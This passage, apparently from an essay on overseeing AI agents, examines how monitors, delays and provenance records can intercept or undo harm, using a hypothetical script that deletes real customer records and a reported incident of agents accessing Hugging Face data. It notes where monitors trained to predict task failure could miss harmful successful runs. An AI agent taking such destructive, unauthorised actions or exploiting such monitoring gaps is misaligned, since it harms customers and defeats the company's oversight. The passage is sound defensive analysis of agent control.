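Some actions can't be undone by a later compensating action. *Fault Tolerance* (Kuz and Heiser, 2020) gives the example of cash that a machine has already dispensed. A sent email is similar, because a correction doesn't make the recipient forget the first message. If an agent discloses personal data, the company can ask the recipient to delete it but can't easily check for copies. In July, Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but it couldn't undo the agents' earlier access to its data.

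The company has to intervene before these actions take effect, and it may be able to give itself more time by adding a delay. A mail server could hold an agent's messages for ten minutes, and a database could hide deleted records for a week before removing them. Such a delay increases *h*, the time until the harm is done, in the comparison *d* + *r* + *s* < *h*. Adding a delay can be easier than making the monitor faster.

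### What records can do after the harm

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that provenance records available only after harm can help investigate it but can't support interception or recovery. Agents often take irreversible actions, so Hu and colleagues want monitors to estimate the risk of a run as it happens and interrupt it in time.

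They are right about interception if the harm is a single event, because a record of a deletion can't prevent that deletion. But harm often comes in stages, and a record that arrives too late to prevent one stage may still arrive in time to prevent the next. If the company learns at 17:10 that the script has deleted real customers, it still has nearly nine hours to cancel the job on C. In July, the first confirmed disclosure came early on the 11th, and the agents were active at Hugging Face until the afternoon of the 13th.

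The claim about recovery seems too strong. Refunding a payment or restoring a customer record happens after the harm, and somebody needs a record to know what to refund or restore. Later records also help to assign responsibility, which Hu and colleagues want provenance to do. They define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability if that party's decisions had been removed. An investigator can estimate this only from preserved evidence.

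Their experiments give some support for early warning. They trained monitors to predict from the first part of a run whether the agent would fail, and the monitors did much better than chance on four benchmarks. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, one warning sign, a badly aimed search, typically appeared a quarter of the way through a run and had a failure risk of 0.51. Another, an explicit error message, had a risk of 0.55 but typically appeared only after 81% of the run.

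If those risks are failure rates, a monitor that stopped every run after a badly aimed search would stop almost as many successful runs as failed ones. These benchmarks also mainly test whether an agent completes its task. In the running example, the script completes its task but also deletes four thousand real customers, so a monitor trained to predict failed tasks could easily miss the deletion.

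### Deadlines for B, C and D

Suppose the script deletes its first record at 17:01:10 and its last a minute later, and D returns "completed" at 18:00.

| Task | When a stop comes too late | Ways to stop it | What remains to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script on B | Partly after 17:01:10, completely after 17:02:10 | End the script on B, or have the database refuse its changes | Restore the real customers |
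| Job on C | After it starts at 02:00, unless C can cancel a running job | Cancel it by job number, or disable its database password | Nothing before 02:00; afterwards, discard the figures and run it again |
| Subtask at D | When D saves its edit, at the latest by 18:00 | Ask D to cancel, or have the document service refuse the edit | Restore the earlier version of the document |

The script deletes 4,600 records in a minute, or about 77 a second. Suppose the monitor receives a record of the deletions after 15 seconds, an automatic rule takes one second to decide, and ending the script takes five. In those 21 seconds the script deletes about 1,600 records, unless it put all its deletions in one transaction. If a person took ten minutes to decide instead, the script would already have deleted all 4,600.

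The company would do better to change the task before it starts. If the script only marked records as deleted and removed them a week later, the company would have a week to restore them. It would still have to stop the job on C, because that job would leave the marked customers out of its figures.

A slow response may be enough for C. OpenAI's rule to pause an activity if staff can't dismiss an alert within 30 minutes would be too slow to stop the script, but it would stop the job if the alert came well before 01:30.

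Even if D doesn't support cancellation, the company can have its document service refuse D's requests, provided D uses a token from the exchange described earlier. This protects the document but not the data that the company sent to D with the task. The company can ask D's owner to delete that data, but normally couldn't verify that the owner had done so.
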